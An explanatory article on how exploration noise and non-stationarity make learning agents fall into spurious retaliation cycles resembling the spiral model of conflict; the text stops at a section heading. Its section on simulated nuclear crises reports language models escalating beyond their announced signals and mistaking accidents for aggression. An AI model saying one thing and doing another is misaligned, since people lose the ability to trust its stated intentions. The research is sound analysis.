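# Exploration noise and non-stationarity as sources of spurious retaliation cycles in multi-agent learning

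## Learning agents, exploration and the spiral model of conflict

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more computer programs ("agents") share an environment and improve by trial and error. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have produced the highest rewards so far. Computer scientists use such agents to study cooperation, economists use them to model pricing software, and newer experiments put language models into the same games.

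Pairs of learning agents sometimes retaliate against each other for long stretches, although both would earn more by stopping. The pattern resembles the spiral model of conflict in international politics, in which two states that want only to be safe each mistake the other's precautions for aggression. But a simple learning agent may have no beliefs about what its partner wants. Exploration noise, the random actions an agent takes to learn about alternatives, can produce the same sequence of moves, and so can two agents changing their behaviour at the same time. A spurious retaliation cycle is a run of hostile acts that looks like mutual misreading but comes from the learning process. Recognising one requires some game theory, some learning theory and a precise statement of the spiral model.

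### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, either to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). The payoffs to one player are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. These numbers are a textbook convention. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, state the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (here 5), R the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). With these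 numbers, players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

A player may defect out of greed, to get the 5 in the table, or only out of fear, to avoid the 0. Both motives lead to the same move, which is a large part of why motives are hard to infer from play.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, today's move can affect tomorrow's. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t rounds away a weight of γ^t. At γ = 0.9, mutual cooperation forever, with a reward of 3 per round, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

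Most of the experiments on learning in this game give the agents a memory of one round. There are four possible previous rounds, so a strategy is a list of four moves, one for each. That makes 16 strategies, and 256 strategy profiles, a profile being the pair of strategies that two agents hold at a given moment. Three of the 16 come up constantly:

| Previous round (own move, partner's move) | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
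|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | C | C |
| C, D | D | D | D |
| D, C | C | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so one defection by either side ends cooperation unless both agents later cooperate by accident in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. A fourth strategy, all-defect, defects regardless of what happened in the last round.

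All three columns have D in the second row, so an agent that cooperated while its opponent defected will defect next. The strategies differ only in what an agent does after its own defection. An observer therefore cannot identify an agent's strategy from a single act of punishment.

A pair of learners can settle into an equilibrium, a strategy profile in which neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Meylahn and Schäfer list three strategies that can form an equilibrium when both agents use them: all-defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why tit-for-tat does not form one in the donation game, a close relative of this game. In the donation game, cooperating costs the giver c and brings the partner b. An agent facing tit-for-tat does better by switching to unconditional cooperation if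 it values the future enough, and to unconditional defection if it does not, so it stops playing tit-for-tat in either case.

The payoffs also matter. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no exploration, cooperating against grim trigger is better than defecting once γ exceeds 1/2. Against win-stay, lose-shift, a single defection gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3), after which cooperation resumes. Any discounting makes the later loss smaller than the earlier gain, so win-stay, lose-shift falls just short of being an equilibrium. An experimenter who wants learners to keep playing it has to raise the reward for cooperation or lower the temptation payoff.

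### Q-learning and the two usual ways to explore

Q-learning is the standard algorithm in this literature. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. In the one-round-memory game the state is the previous round, so the table has eight entries. After each round the agent corrects the one entry it has just used. In the form that Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give, the correction is

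Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. At α = 0 the agent learns nothing, and at α = 1 it discards everything but the latest round.

Suppose two agents have cooperated for a long time, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and the first agent's entry for cooperating after mutual cooperation is 30. Another round of cooperation leaves it unchanged, because 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30. If the partner then defects, the first agent's reward is 0. If the best entry for the new state is 20, the update target is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the entry falls to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 18 = 28.8. The fall is the same whether the partner defected by design or by accident, because the update rule has no term for the cause.

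Larger systems implement the same logic differently. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so it can handle very large sets of states. Policy-based methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry would never find out whether its other entries were wrong. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the dilemma with a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who can keep playing the machine with the best average so far or try another that might be better. Agents handle this dilemma by acting at random some of the time.

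Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it picks uniformly among all its actions, including the preferred one. With two actions, it therefore takes the other action with probability ε/2, which at ε = 0.1 is one round in twenty on average. Mistaking ε for the probability of taking the other action overestimates the noise in such an experiment by a factor of two.

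Softmax exploration, the usual alternative, ties the randomness to the estimates themselves. The agent takes action a with probability

exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. At τ = 1, an action whose estimate is 3 points below the other's comes up about 5% of the time, while one only half a point below comes up about 38% of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent errs equally often in every state. A softmax agent errs most where its estimates are close, so its random defections can cluster after particular events, and a cluster of defections after a particular event is easily taken for a reaction to it.

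Experimenters also choose whether the noise ever stops. Many studies of pricing algorithms shrink ε towards zero so that behaviour eventually settles. Meylahn and Schäfer keep ε constant, arguing that software in a real market must keep adapting.

### When the partner learns too

A partner that explores at a constant rate but never changes its strategy is noisy but predictable on average. If it plays grim trigger and ε is 0.1, it will cooperate after mutual cooperation in 95% of cases, and that rate won't change over time. Q-learning can handle this noise because its repeated small corrections average it out. Zhang and colleagues note that for a single learner in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, the estimates provably converge to the correct values if the learning rate meets certain conditions.

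That guarantee no longer holds if the partner is also learning. Suppose one correction too many changes the partner's top entry from C to D. From then on, cooperating after mutual cooperation meets defection in 95% of cases where it used to meet cooperation. The rules of the game are the same, but the other agent's environment has changed because it includes the partner. When an agent's environment changes because the other agents in it are learning, this is called non-stationarity. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe it as a moving learning target. Deep learning can make it worse. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that deep agents usually train on a stored memory of past rounds, some of which record how a partner behaved under a policy it has since dropped.

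Usage of "non-stationarity" varies. Lyu and Amato (2020), in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count both other agents' exploration and their learning as sources of it. When explaining hostility, it is better to treat the two separately, because either can be switched off in a partner while the other continues.

Exploration becomes a larger nuisance as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is

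1 − (1 − ε)^n.

At ε = 0.05, the chance that at least one agent picks at random in a given round is just under 10% for two agents and about 40% for ten. If each agent has two actions, half the random picks match the action the agent already prefers, so the chance that at least one of the ten does the opposite of what it prefers is about 22%. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the alter-exploration problem, because each agent has to estimate the value of its own actions from rounds that other agents' random moves have disturbed.

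The damage can be severe even among agents with identical interests. Palmer and colleagues use the Climb Game, in which two teammates each pick A, B or C and receive the same reward. They each earn 11, the highest reward, if both pick A, but lose 30 if one picks A and the other picks B. Against a teammate who picks at random, A averages about −6 and C about +2. Agents that judge actions by their average return therefore drift away from A, although neither has any reason to harm the other.

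One remedy is to make learners give less weight to results that are worse than expected. Hysteretic Q-learning, for example, uses a smaller learning rate for such results, on the assumption that a teammate was exploring. Lyu and Amato observe that researchers have traditionally treated randomness in the environment and shifts in a teammate's policy as indistinguishable to the learner. Their method uses the spread of past returns to estimate which of the two is more likely. Assuming that a teammate was exploring is safe in a team game, because no teammate benefits from a bad result, but in the prisoner's dilemma a partner may defect either by accident or to gain a reward of 5.

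### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how conflicts grow. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), he used the prisoner's dilemma, the game discussed above, to work out when states can realise their common interests even though measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe.

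In the spiral model, two states have differences that they could bridge, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. States that arm for defence "get too much and too little", according to a line of the 1976 book quoted in the NonZero Newsletter. They get too much because the same weapons could be used to attack, and too little because frightened neighbours arm in turn. Each government knows its own aims are peaceful and assumes the other side knows this too, so it reads the other's arming as malice and responds with threats or punishment. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, the punishment makes the other side more belligerent, and the first side concludes that it punished too mildly. The model implies that the remedy is conciliation. In the strict sense, a misperception spiral is escalation between parties who each want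 security and mistake the other's defensive acts for aggression.

The deterrence model assumes a real aggressor that may underestimate how willing other states are to fight. If a defender makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, the aggressor takes it for weakness and demands more. When the defender finally stands firm, the aggressor no longer believes the warning and goes too far. The model therefore recommends firmness from the start. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, warns against confusing this model with deterrence theory in general, which need not assume that the adversary is highly expansionist, that common interests are small, or that concessions look like weakness.

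The two models recommend opposite policies, so a wrong diagnosis is harmful. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, insists that a spiral process does not prove that the spiral model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, and both sides misjudged a good deal, but in his view the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict of aims, because Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China. Spirals can also occur without a mistake. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, applies the word to any self-reinforcing conflict, and one of his types arises when states knowingly take measures for their own security that also threaten others.

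### One trace, two histories

Jervis had governments in mind, which at least have intentions to misread. Learning agents add a possibility that he had no reason to consider. Take this invented trace, a trace being the recorded sequence of actions without any information about what caused them:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
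| **Agent B** | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D |

A misperception spiral fits this pattern of play well. In this account, A wants only to be safe but wrongly comes to expect an attack, so it defects in round 4 as a precaution. B had not planned to attack, but it mistakes the precaution for aggression and defects in round 5 to defend itself. A takes this as confirmation of its fear, and from then on each side treats the other's defensive moves as evidence of hostility.

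Exploration fits the spiral model equally well. Suppose A and B are epsilon-greedy Q-learners with ε = 0.1, and both their Q-tables implement grim trigger. In round 4, A randomly picks D. Every later move follows grim trigger: B plays D after (C, D), A plays D after (D, C), and both play D after (D, D). With two such agents, a random defection interrupts mutual cooperation about once in ten rounds.

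B's defection in round 5 is retaliation in both histories, in the sense that B would not have defected if A had not defected first. It depends on B's belief about what A wanted only in the misperception spiral.

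## When is a retaliation cycle spurious?

An observer who concludes from that trace that A and B fought because they misread each other has accepted five premises:

1. Hostile acts follow hostile acts.
2. Each hostile act is a response to the one before it.
3. The response depends on what the agent takes its partner to want.
4. The agent is wrong about what its partner wants.
5. If the agent found out what its partner wants, the conflict would end.

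The trace shows only that hostile acts follow one another. Whether B's defection in round 5 was a response to A's defection in round 4 depends on what B would have done if A had cooperated, which the trace doesn't show. It also doesn't show what B thought A wanted. Most experimental checks of the premises therefore intervene on the agents instead of just recording them.

A learning artifact is a pattern that comes from exploration, from policy updating or from something training left behind. It can satisfy the early premises and still fail the later ones:

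| Learning artifact | How it arises | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Both agents happen to explore with D in neighbouring rounds | The second defection is not a response to the first |
| Echo | One accidental defection sets off back-and-forth punishment between two reciprocating agents | The punishment depends on the partner's move, not on a view of its aims |
| Chasing cycle | Each learner keeps adapting to a policy that the other has already begun to abandon | A defection may answer nothing in the round before, and no view of the partner's aims enters |
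| Training residue | A trained agent defects in a situation it seldom met in training | The agent may defect whatever its partner does, and no view of the partner's aims enters |

The chasing cycle is hard to classify because each learner's policy responds to the other's over thousands of rounds, but its individual moves need not respond to the other's moves. If defection has earned more reward over the last few hundred rounds, it becomes the agent's highest-valued action, and the agent then defects even in rounds that follow perfect cooperation.

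Training residue is a simpler source of spurious cycles. Suppose a Q-learner seldom reached mutual defection during training. Its two Q-values for that state will still be close to their arbitrary initial values. If the value for defection started higher, the agent will respond to mutual defection by defecting again, and will keep doing so if the experimenter turns learning off. Two such agents appear to be retaliating against each other, but neither has had much evidence about whether cooperating would be better.

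A retaliation cycle is spurious if it fits the pattern of a misperception spiral but comes from a learning artifact rather than a wrong belief about the partner's aims. "Spurious" describes the diagnosis, since the retaliation can be real and the damage is real whatever the cause. With the textbook prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two agents who slide from mutual cooperation into mutual defection each lose 2 points per round.

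A retaliation cycle isn't necessarily spurious because it started by accident. If A explores, and B then decides that A is hostile and acts on that belief, exploration triggered the conflict but B's mistaken belief sustains it. A cycle without any misreading isn't necessarily spurious either, because two agents with incompatible aims can fight while understanding each other perfectly.

### Errors of action and errors of observation

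The literature on noise in repeated games distinguishes errors in carrying out an action from errors in perceiving one. B cannot tell whether a defection was exploratory or deliberate, but it can still perceive correctly that a defection occurred, so the echo that follows need not be a misperception spiral.

In an error of action, a player means to cooperate but defects. Wu and Axelrod (1995) treat noise as random errors in implementing a choice in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives the example of a player who lacks the resources to help. If μ is the error rate, a player who would have cooperated with probability χ does so with probability (1 − μ)χ.

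In an observation error, a player cooperates but the partner sees a defection. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) models a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player sees the other's move. Each instead gets a private signal, good or bad, that usually matches the other's move.

Exploration belongs with errors of action because A really defects and B sees it correctly. The fit isn't perfect, since the learning algorithm selected defection and carried it out correctly. But it still resembles an error because A's estimates favoured cooperation and A did not defect in order to exploit B.

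An accidental defection can be very hard to tell apart afterwards from a cooperative move misread as a defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating. If A defects by accident in round 4, B defects in round 5, A in round 6, B in round 7, and so on. If A instead cooperates in round 4 but B wrongly sees a defection, the moves from round 5 onwards are the same. The recorded moves differ only in round 4, and in the second history B's defection in round 5 looks unprovoked.

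When exploration starts an echo, neither agent is mistaken about A's defection, but B could be mistaken about the reason for it. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses "misperception" for imperfect observation of an adversary's actions and "mistrust" for uncertainty about its preferences or capabilities. The spiral model requires mistrust in this sense, although it usually calls it misperception. An echo is a misperception in the spiral model's sense only if B's next move depends on an estimate of why A defected, and tit-for-tat contains no such estimate.

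In *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015), subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8. Some subjects saw only their partner's actual move, while others also saw the intended one. When intentions were visible, more than two thirds of subjects used strategies that ignored the actual move, and cooperation rose to about the level in games without errors. But when the returns to cooperation were low, about 15% of subjects punished partners who had defected by accident.

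Most of these people responded to a defection according to the intention behind it. The same trace could therefore come from an echo between two tit-for-tat programs or from a real misreading between two people.

### Whether a lookup table can misread

A sceptic will say that a Q-learner cannot misread anyone, because the values in its table are estimates of its own future reward and so cannot be false about its partner's aims. In the worked example of Q-learning above, one defection lowered the value of cooperating from 30 to 28.8. Calling that fall suspicion would not help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the update rule.

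The functional answer defines an internal state by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, an agent has a reading of its partner's intentions if it has a state that shifts with evidence about those intentions, guides its actions and can be wrong. A Q-table meets part of this definition. A low entry for cooperating makes the agent defect, and the entry can be wrong, for instance when the partner has gone back to cooperating and the agent hasn't yet found out. The table then holds an outdated expectation about the partner's behaviour.

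But the Q-table entry does not respond to evidence about intentions, because the update ignores why the partner defected. An agent with a one-round memory and a standard Q-table therefore fails the functional test too. The functionalist agrees with the sceptic about this agent, but objects to what its table tracks rather than to its being a table.

The difference matters once the agent becomes slightly more complicated. Suppose a designer adds to the state a guess, based on past play, about whether the partner's last defection was accidental, and the agent learns to punish only the defections it classes as deliberate. The agent still uses a lookup table, but it can now class an accident as an attack and retaliate for that reason. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* presents a related technique for the noisy prisoner's dilemma, symbolic noise detection, which tests whether an anomaly in the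 other player's behaviour is noise or a deliberate change.

Even a program like that sorts moves only into accidental and deliberate. It doesn't distinguish deliberate defectors who are greedy from those who are frightened, and the spiral model depends on that distinction. Reading intentions is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer can build in more or less of it. The functional answer is more useful to an experimenter because it specifies what to look for. It also leaves open whether a neural network has learned to track its partner's motives without anyone having planned it.

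### Price wars in which nobody suspects anybody

When agents retaliate without misreading each other, the retaliation isn't necessarily an artifact. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a cartel whose members restrict output to keep the price high. The firms can't see each other's output, only the market price, which also moves with demand. They settle on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all switch to the larger outputs they would choose without a cartel. They do this for T − 1 periods and then go back to restricting output.

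In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work out that the others have no reason to. When the price is low, firms therefore learn only that demand was weak, but they still start the price war.

The reason lies in what a firm's membership of the cartel is worth. Let G be its expected profit in a normal period, L its expected profit in a price-war period, γ the discount factor, and F the probability that the price falls below the trigger in a normal period. The expected value of the firm's profits is

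V = L/(1 − γ) + (G − L)/(1 − γ + (γ − γ^T)F).

A firm that secretly produces a little more raises its own G, but it also pushes the market price down, which raises F and makes a price war more likely. At the equilibrium output, the gain and the loss balance. If the firms ignored every low price, there would be no price war. T would equal 1 and γ − γ^T would be zero, so F would drop out of the formula. Each firm would then do better by producing more, and the cartel would collapse. The firms punish a fall in demand because otherwise they could not deter cheating.

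Green and Porter give an example in which a firm checks the price weekly, F is 2.5% and T is 11. A ten-week price war then breaks out about once a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

The firms already know that nobody cheated, and none holds a false belief about another, although ten weeks of low prices followed by a sudden recovery would look to an outsider like a dispute and its resolution. The pattern is not a learning artifact either, since these firms neither explore nor revise their strategies. Before calling a cycle spurious, an experimenter has to rule out deliberate punishment as well as misreading.

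The same logic weakens one reading of the experiment by Rand and colleagues. Cooperation rose when subjects could see intentions, which suggests that they had been misjudging their partners. But visible intentions also change the incentives. In the low-return version of the game, defecting in every round is the only equilibrium when intentions are hidden, while cooperation can be an equilibrium when they are visible, because nobody can pass off a deliberate defection as an accident. Even subjects who had understood their partners might therefore have cooperated more once intentions were visible. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to intentions, but weaker evidence that false beliefs had been reducing cooperation.

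Letting players explain themselves has mixed effects on cooperation. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let subjects say which move they had intended. Subjects could lie, but most messages were honest. Cooperation rose when its returns were high but fell when they were low.

### Misperception also produces cycles

*Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) shows that a real misperception spiral can repeatedly stop and start, so a conflict that does this need not have a mechanical cause.

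The model has two groups, each of which is either normal or, with a small probability μ₀, committed to aggression. Normal groups want peace if the other side is peaceful and want to fight if it isn't. That makes the game a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting would be better whatever the other side did. The groups act in turn, and a new generation takes each turn. A generation sees only one signal of how the other side last treated it. A peaceful act looks aggressive with probability π, but an aggressive act never looks peaceful.

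One false signal is enough to start a conflict. The generation that receives it strikes back, the next generation on the other side sees real aggression and does the same, and nobody knows who began. But every generation does know that a signal could have gone wrong at any earlier date. When t periods have passed since the last fresh start, the probability that the other group is committed to aggression, given an aggressive signal, is

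μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)^t)).

(1 − π)^t is the probability that no signal has gone wrong so far. It shrinks as t grows, so an accidental start becomes more likely and aggression becomes less informative about the other side.

Suppose, for illustration, that μ₀ is 10% and π is 5%. After an aggressive signal in period 1, the probability that the other group is committed to aggression is 69%. After the same signal in period 5 it is 33%, and in period 8 it is just under 25%. If a normal group will risk a peaceful act whenever this probability is below 25%, the generation in period 8 acts peacefully whatever signal it has seen. Cooperation then resumes unless the other group is committed to aggression, and it lasts until another signal is mistaken.

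All five premises can hold in such a conflict. Each side fights in response to the other because it thinks the other may be an aggressor. When both groups are normal, that suspicion is mistaken, even if it is reasonable. The conflict ends once the suspicion has faded enough. The conflict also depends on forgetting how it began, because a group that learned it had started the fighting would realise that the other side's hostility was no evidence of that side's character, and would make peace at once.

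Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that π can represent the chance that leaders do something they did not intend, instead of the chance of an observation error, without changing the mathematics. An unintended action can therefore cause a real misreading of aims, provided the agents form a view of each other's aims.

The timing of conflicts does little to identify their cause. In the basic model peace returns on a fixed schedule, but in a variant where the generations don't know the date, it returns with a constant probability each period. Two exploring agents that follow grim trigger also leave mutual defection with a constant probability, because both have to explore with C in the same round. At ε = 0.1 this happens in 0.05 × 0.05 of rounds, or one in 400. Both the variant and the exploring agents therefore produce many short conflicts and a few very long ones.

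Reducing the noise doesn't distinguish them either. As π approaches zero in the model, conflicts start less often but last longer, because aggression becomes more convincing evidence of bad character. The grim-trigger agents also fight less often and for longer as ε falls, but this is because two simultaneous accidents become less likely.

### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

A trace doesn't show what each side expected, but Payne (2026) recorded this in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had three commercial language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation in writing, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move without knowing the opponent's choice. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored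 them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

Comparing each prediction with the opponent's move gives the size of the error and its direction:

| Model making the forecast | Average size of error | Average of actual minus predicted | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 11% |

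The direction of a model's forecasting error matters more than its size, because in the spiral model each side expects more hostility than the other intends. That would appear as a negative number in the middle column. Gemini fits this pattern, and Payne suggests that its overestimates may explain some of its aggression. GPT-5.2 expected more restraint than it met, and Claude had almost no bias. Payne also reports that when the models underestimated an opponent, they did so by 135 to 179 points on average, but this excludes every forecast that was accurate or too high, so it cannot show a general tendency to optimism. None of these figures is very reliable, because they come from only 21 games.

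The games also contained something close to exploration noise. Whenever a model chose a move at the nuclear level, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps higher. The program disclosed the change only to the model whose move it had replaced. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended.

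Payne found that the opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of a "consistent escalation bias". Ordinary Q-learners cannot provide this kind of evidence, because they don't state a view of their partner's character that can be compared with the facts.

When a model treats an opponent's accidental escalation as deliberate, Payne calls it the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's conduct by their character rather than their circumstances. That may be too harsh, because accidents affected only about 7% of roughly 650 moves, while Claude went at least 50 points beyond its announced signal on about 18% of its turns and Gemini on about 24%. An opponent that assumed a surprise escalation was deliberate may often have been right, and may have reasoned well even when it was wrong, as a generation in *Cycles of Conflict*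 can when it misjudges a peaceful neighbour.

The forecasts are therefore good evidence of whether a model was wrong about its opponent's behaviour, but weaker evidence of whether it was wrong about the opponent's aims, since a model could predict a strike exactly and still mistake fear for ambition. They also don't establish whether the expectation drove the response. Each model had its own forecast in front of it when it chose a move, so the forecast could have influenced the choice, but it may not have. Payne points to a case where the link looks weak. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept describing its worsening position and kept choosing restraint.

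The premise that better understanding would end the conflict is the weakest, because Payne built the game so that even players who understood each other perfectly would have something to fight over. He made one state the aggressor in every match, and any territory one side gained, the other lost. In one scenario, he told a model outright that its opponent wanted to overthrow its government.

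## How one random defection echoes between reciprocating agents

When two tit-for-tat players are cooperating, one accidental defection starts an echo in which they take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Only another accident can stop the echo. If the agents keep exploring, more accidents are certain to happen, and they can either restore cooperation or turn the echo into mutual defection.

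### The four-state Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. Here the state is the last pair of moves, with A's move written first. Under tit-for-tat, each player intends to copy its partner's last move, but each intended move flips with probability e, independently of the other player's. For an epsilon-greedy agent with two actions, e = ε/2, so ε = 0.05 gives e = 0.025, or an average of one accidental move in forty.

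After CD, for example, A intends D and B intends C. The pair reaches DC if neither move flips, CC if only A's flips, DD if only B's flips, and CD again if both flip. The full set of probabilities is:

| From | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | e² |
| **CD** | e(1 − e) | e² | (1 − e)² | e(1 − e) |
| **DC** | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² | e² | e(1 − e) |
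| **DD** | e² | e(1 − e) | e(1 − e) | (1 − e)² |

Each row and each column of the table adds up to 1. If the pair has a 1/4 chance of being in each state now, its chance of being in CC next round is 1/4 times the sum of the CC column, which is 1/4 again. The same holds for the other three states. As long as e is strictly between 0 and 1, every entry in the table is positive, so this is the only long-run distribution, and the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each state over the long run.

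Two tit-for-tat players in a noisy match therefore earn an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, down from 3 without noise and the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. The blog post *tit for tat dark side* credits the result to P. Molander, whose 1985 article also used a Markov model.

How often both agents cooperate in the long run does not depend on the noise level e, because the pair is running two separate sequences of copied moves. A's move in round 1 sets B's intended move in round 2, which sets A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts the other sequence. Each sequence stays at C until an accident turns it to D, and stays at D until another accident turns it back, so in the long run it is at C half the time, however rare the accidents are. The two sequences never affect each other, so both are at C a quarter of the time.

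Lower noise only delays the decline. Starting from mutual cooperation, the chance that both players cooperate t rounds later is

[(1 + (1 − 2e)^t) / 2]².

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents start out cooperating, and each action flips independently with probability e. At e = 0.025, the chance that both cooperate is 64% after 10 rounds, 37% after 30 and 29% after 50. At e = 0.001, it takes about 250 rounds to fall to 64%, so a short experiment can make tit-for-tat look much more robust to noise than it is.

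An alternating echo ends when exactly one of the two moves flips. This happens with probability 2e(1 − e), or 0.04875 at e = 0.025, so the average echo lasts 1/0.04875, or about 20 rounds. If the flipped move belongs to the player who was about to punish, both cooperate. If it belongs to the player who was about to cooperate, both defect. These outcomes are equally likely, so half of all echoes end in mutual defection, which also lasts about 20 rounds and nearly always gives way to another echo. With one move in forty flipped by accident, half of all recorded moves are defections.

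The see-saw pattern would help an observer recognise an echo, but it depends on the players moving at the same time. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares this simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. When tit-for-tat players take turns, an accidental defection leads the other player to defect, then the first, and so on without a break. The strategies and the accident are the same as before, but the record now shows continuous mutual defection, as it would in a misperception spiral.

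### Four strategies under the same noise

Other strategies react very differently to the same accident. Suppose A defects by mistake in round 4 and nothing else goes wrong. Contrite tit-for-tat, a variant that accepts punishment for its own mistakes, is included for comparison:

| Both players use | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD |
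| Contrite tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | CC | CC |
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC |

The grim-trigger pair and the win-stay, lose-shift pair are indistinguishable up to round 5. After that, the grim-trigger pair defects for a very long time, while the win-stay, lose-shift pair soon returns to cooperation.

Grim trigger with a one-round memory does worst. Let q be the long-run share of rounds in which both players cooperate. After such a round both intend C, and they manage it with probability (1 − e)². After any other round both intend D, so they cooperate only if both moves flip, which has probability e². Hence

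q = q(1 − e)² + (1 − q)e², which gives q = e/2.

At e = 0.025, that is 1.25%. More noise raises the figure, because the double accidents that end mutual defection become more common.

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after a partner's cooperation and, with probability g, after a defection. There are still two separate sequences of copies, but each now moves from C to D with probability e and from D to C with probability f = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e. Each sequence's long-run chance of being at C is f/(f + e). With g = 1/3 and e = 0.025, f is 0.342 and this chance is 93.2%, so both sequences are at C in about 87% of rounds (0.932²).

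Two win-stay, lose-shift players both intend C after a round in which their moves matched and D after a round in which they differed. Because they always intend the same move, their moves differ only if exactly one flips, which happens in any round with probability a = 2e(1 − e). They then both intend to defect for one round before returning to cooperation. The fraction of rounds in which both cooperate is (1 − a)(1 − e)² + ae², or about 90% at e = 0.025.

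| Both players use | Mutual cooperation, e = 0.025 | Mutual cooperation, e = 0.1 | Average payoff, e = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 25% | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1.25% | 5% | 1.10 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 87% | 62% | 2.93 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 90% | 67% | 2.88 |

Generous players earn slightly more than win-stay, lose-shift players, even though they cooperate with each other less often. When their cooperation fails, usually only one of them defects, so they still average 2.5 each. Win-stay, lose-shift players recover from an accidental defection through a round of mutual defection, in which each earns only 1.

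To recover from an error, win-stay, lose-shift also needs the players to move simultaneously. Neill shows that if they take turns, one error sends them into a repeating six-turn cycle that includes both exploitation and mutual defection. Firm But Fair, which defects only after being exploited, recovers when players take turns but echoes the error when they move simultaneously.

All these shares are for agents with fixed strategies, but when an agent is learning, the same noise also shifts the estimates it bases its strategy on.

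### How much forgiveness is safe

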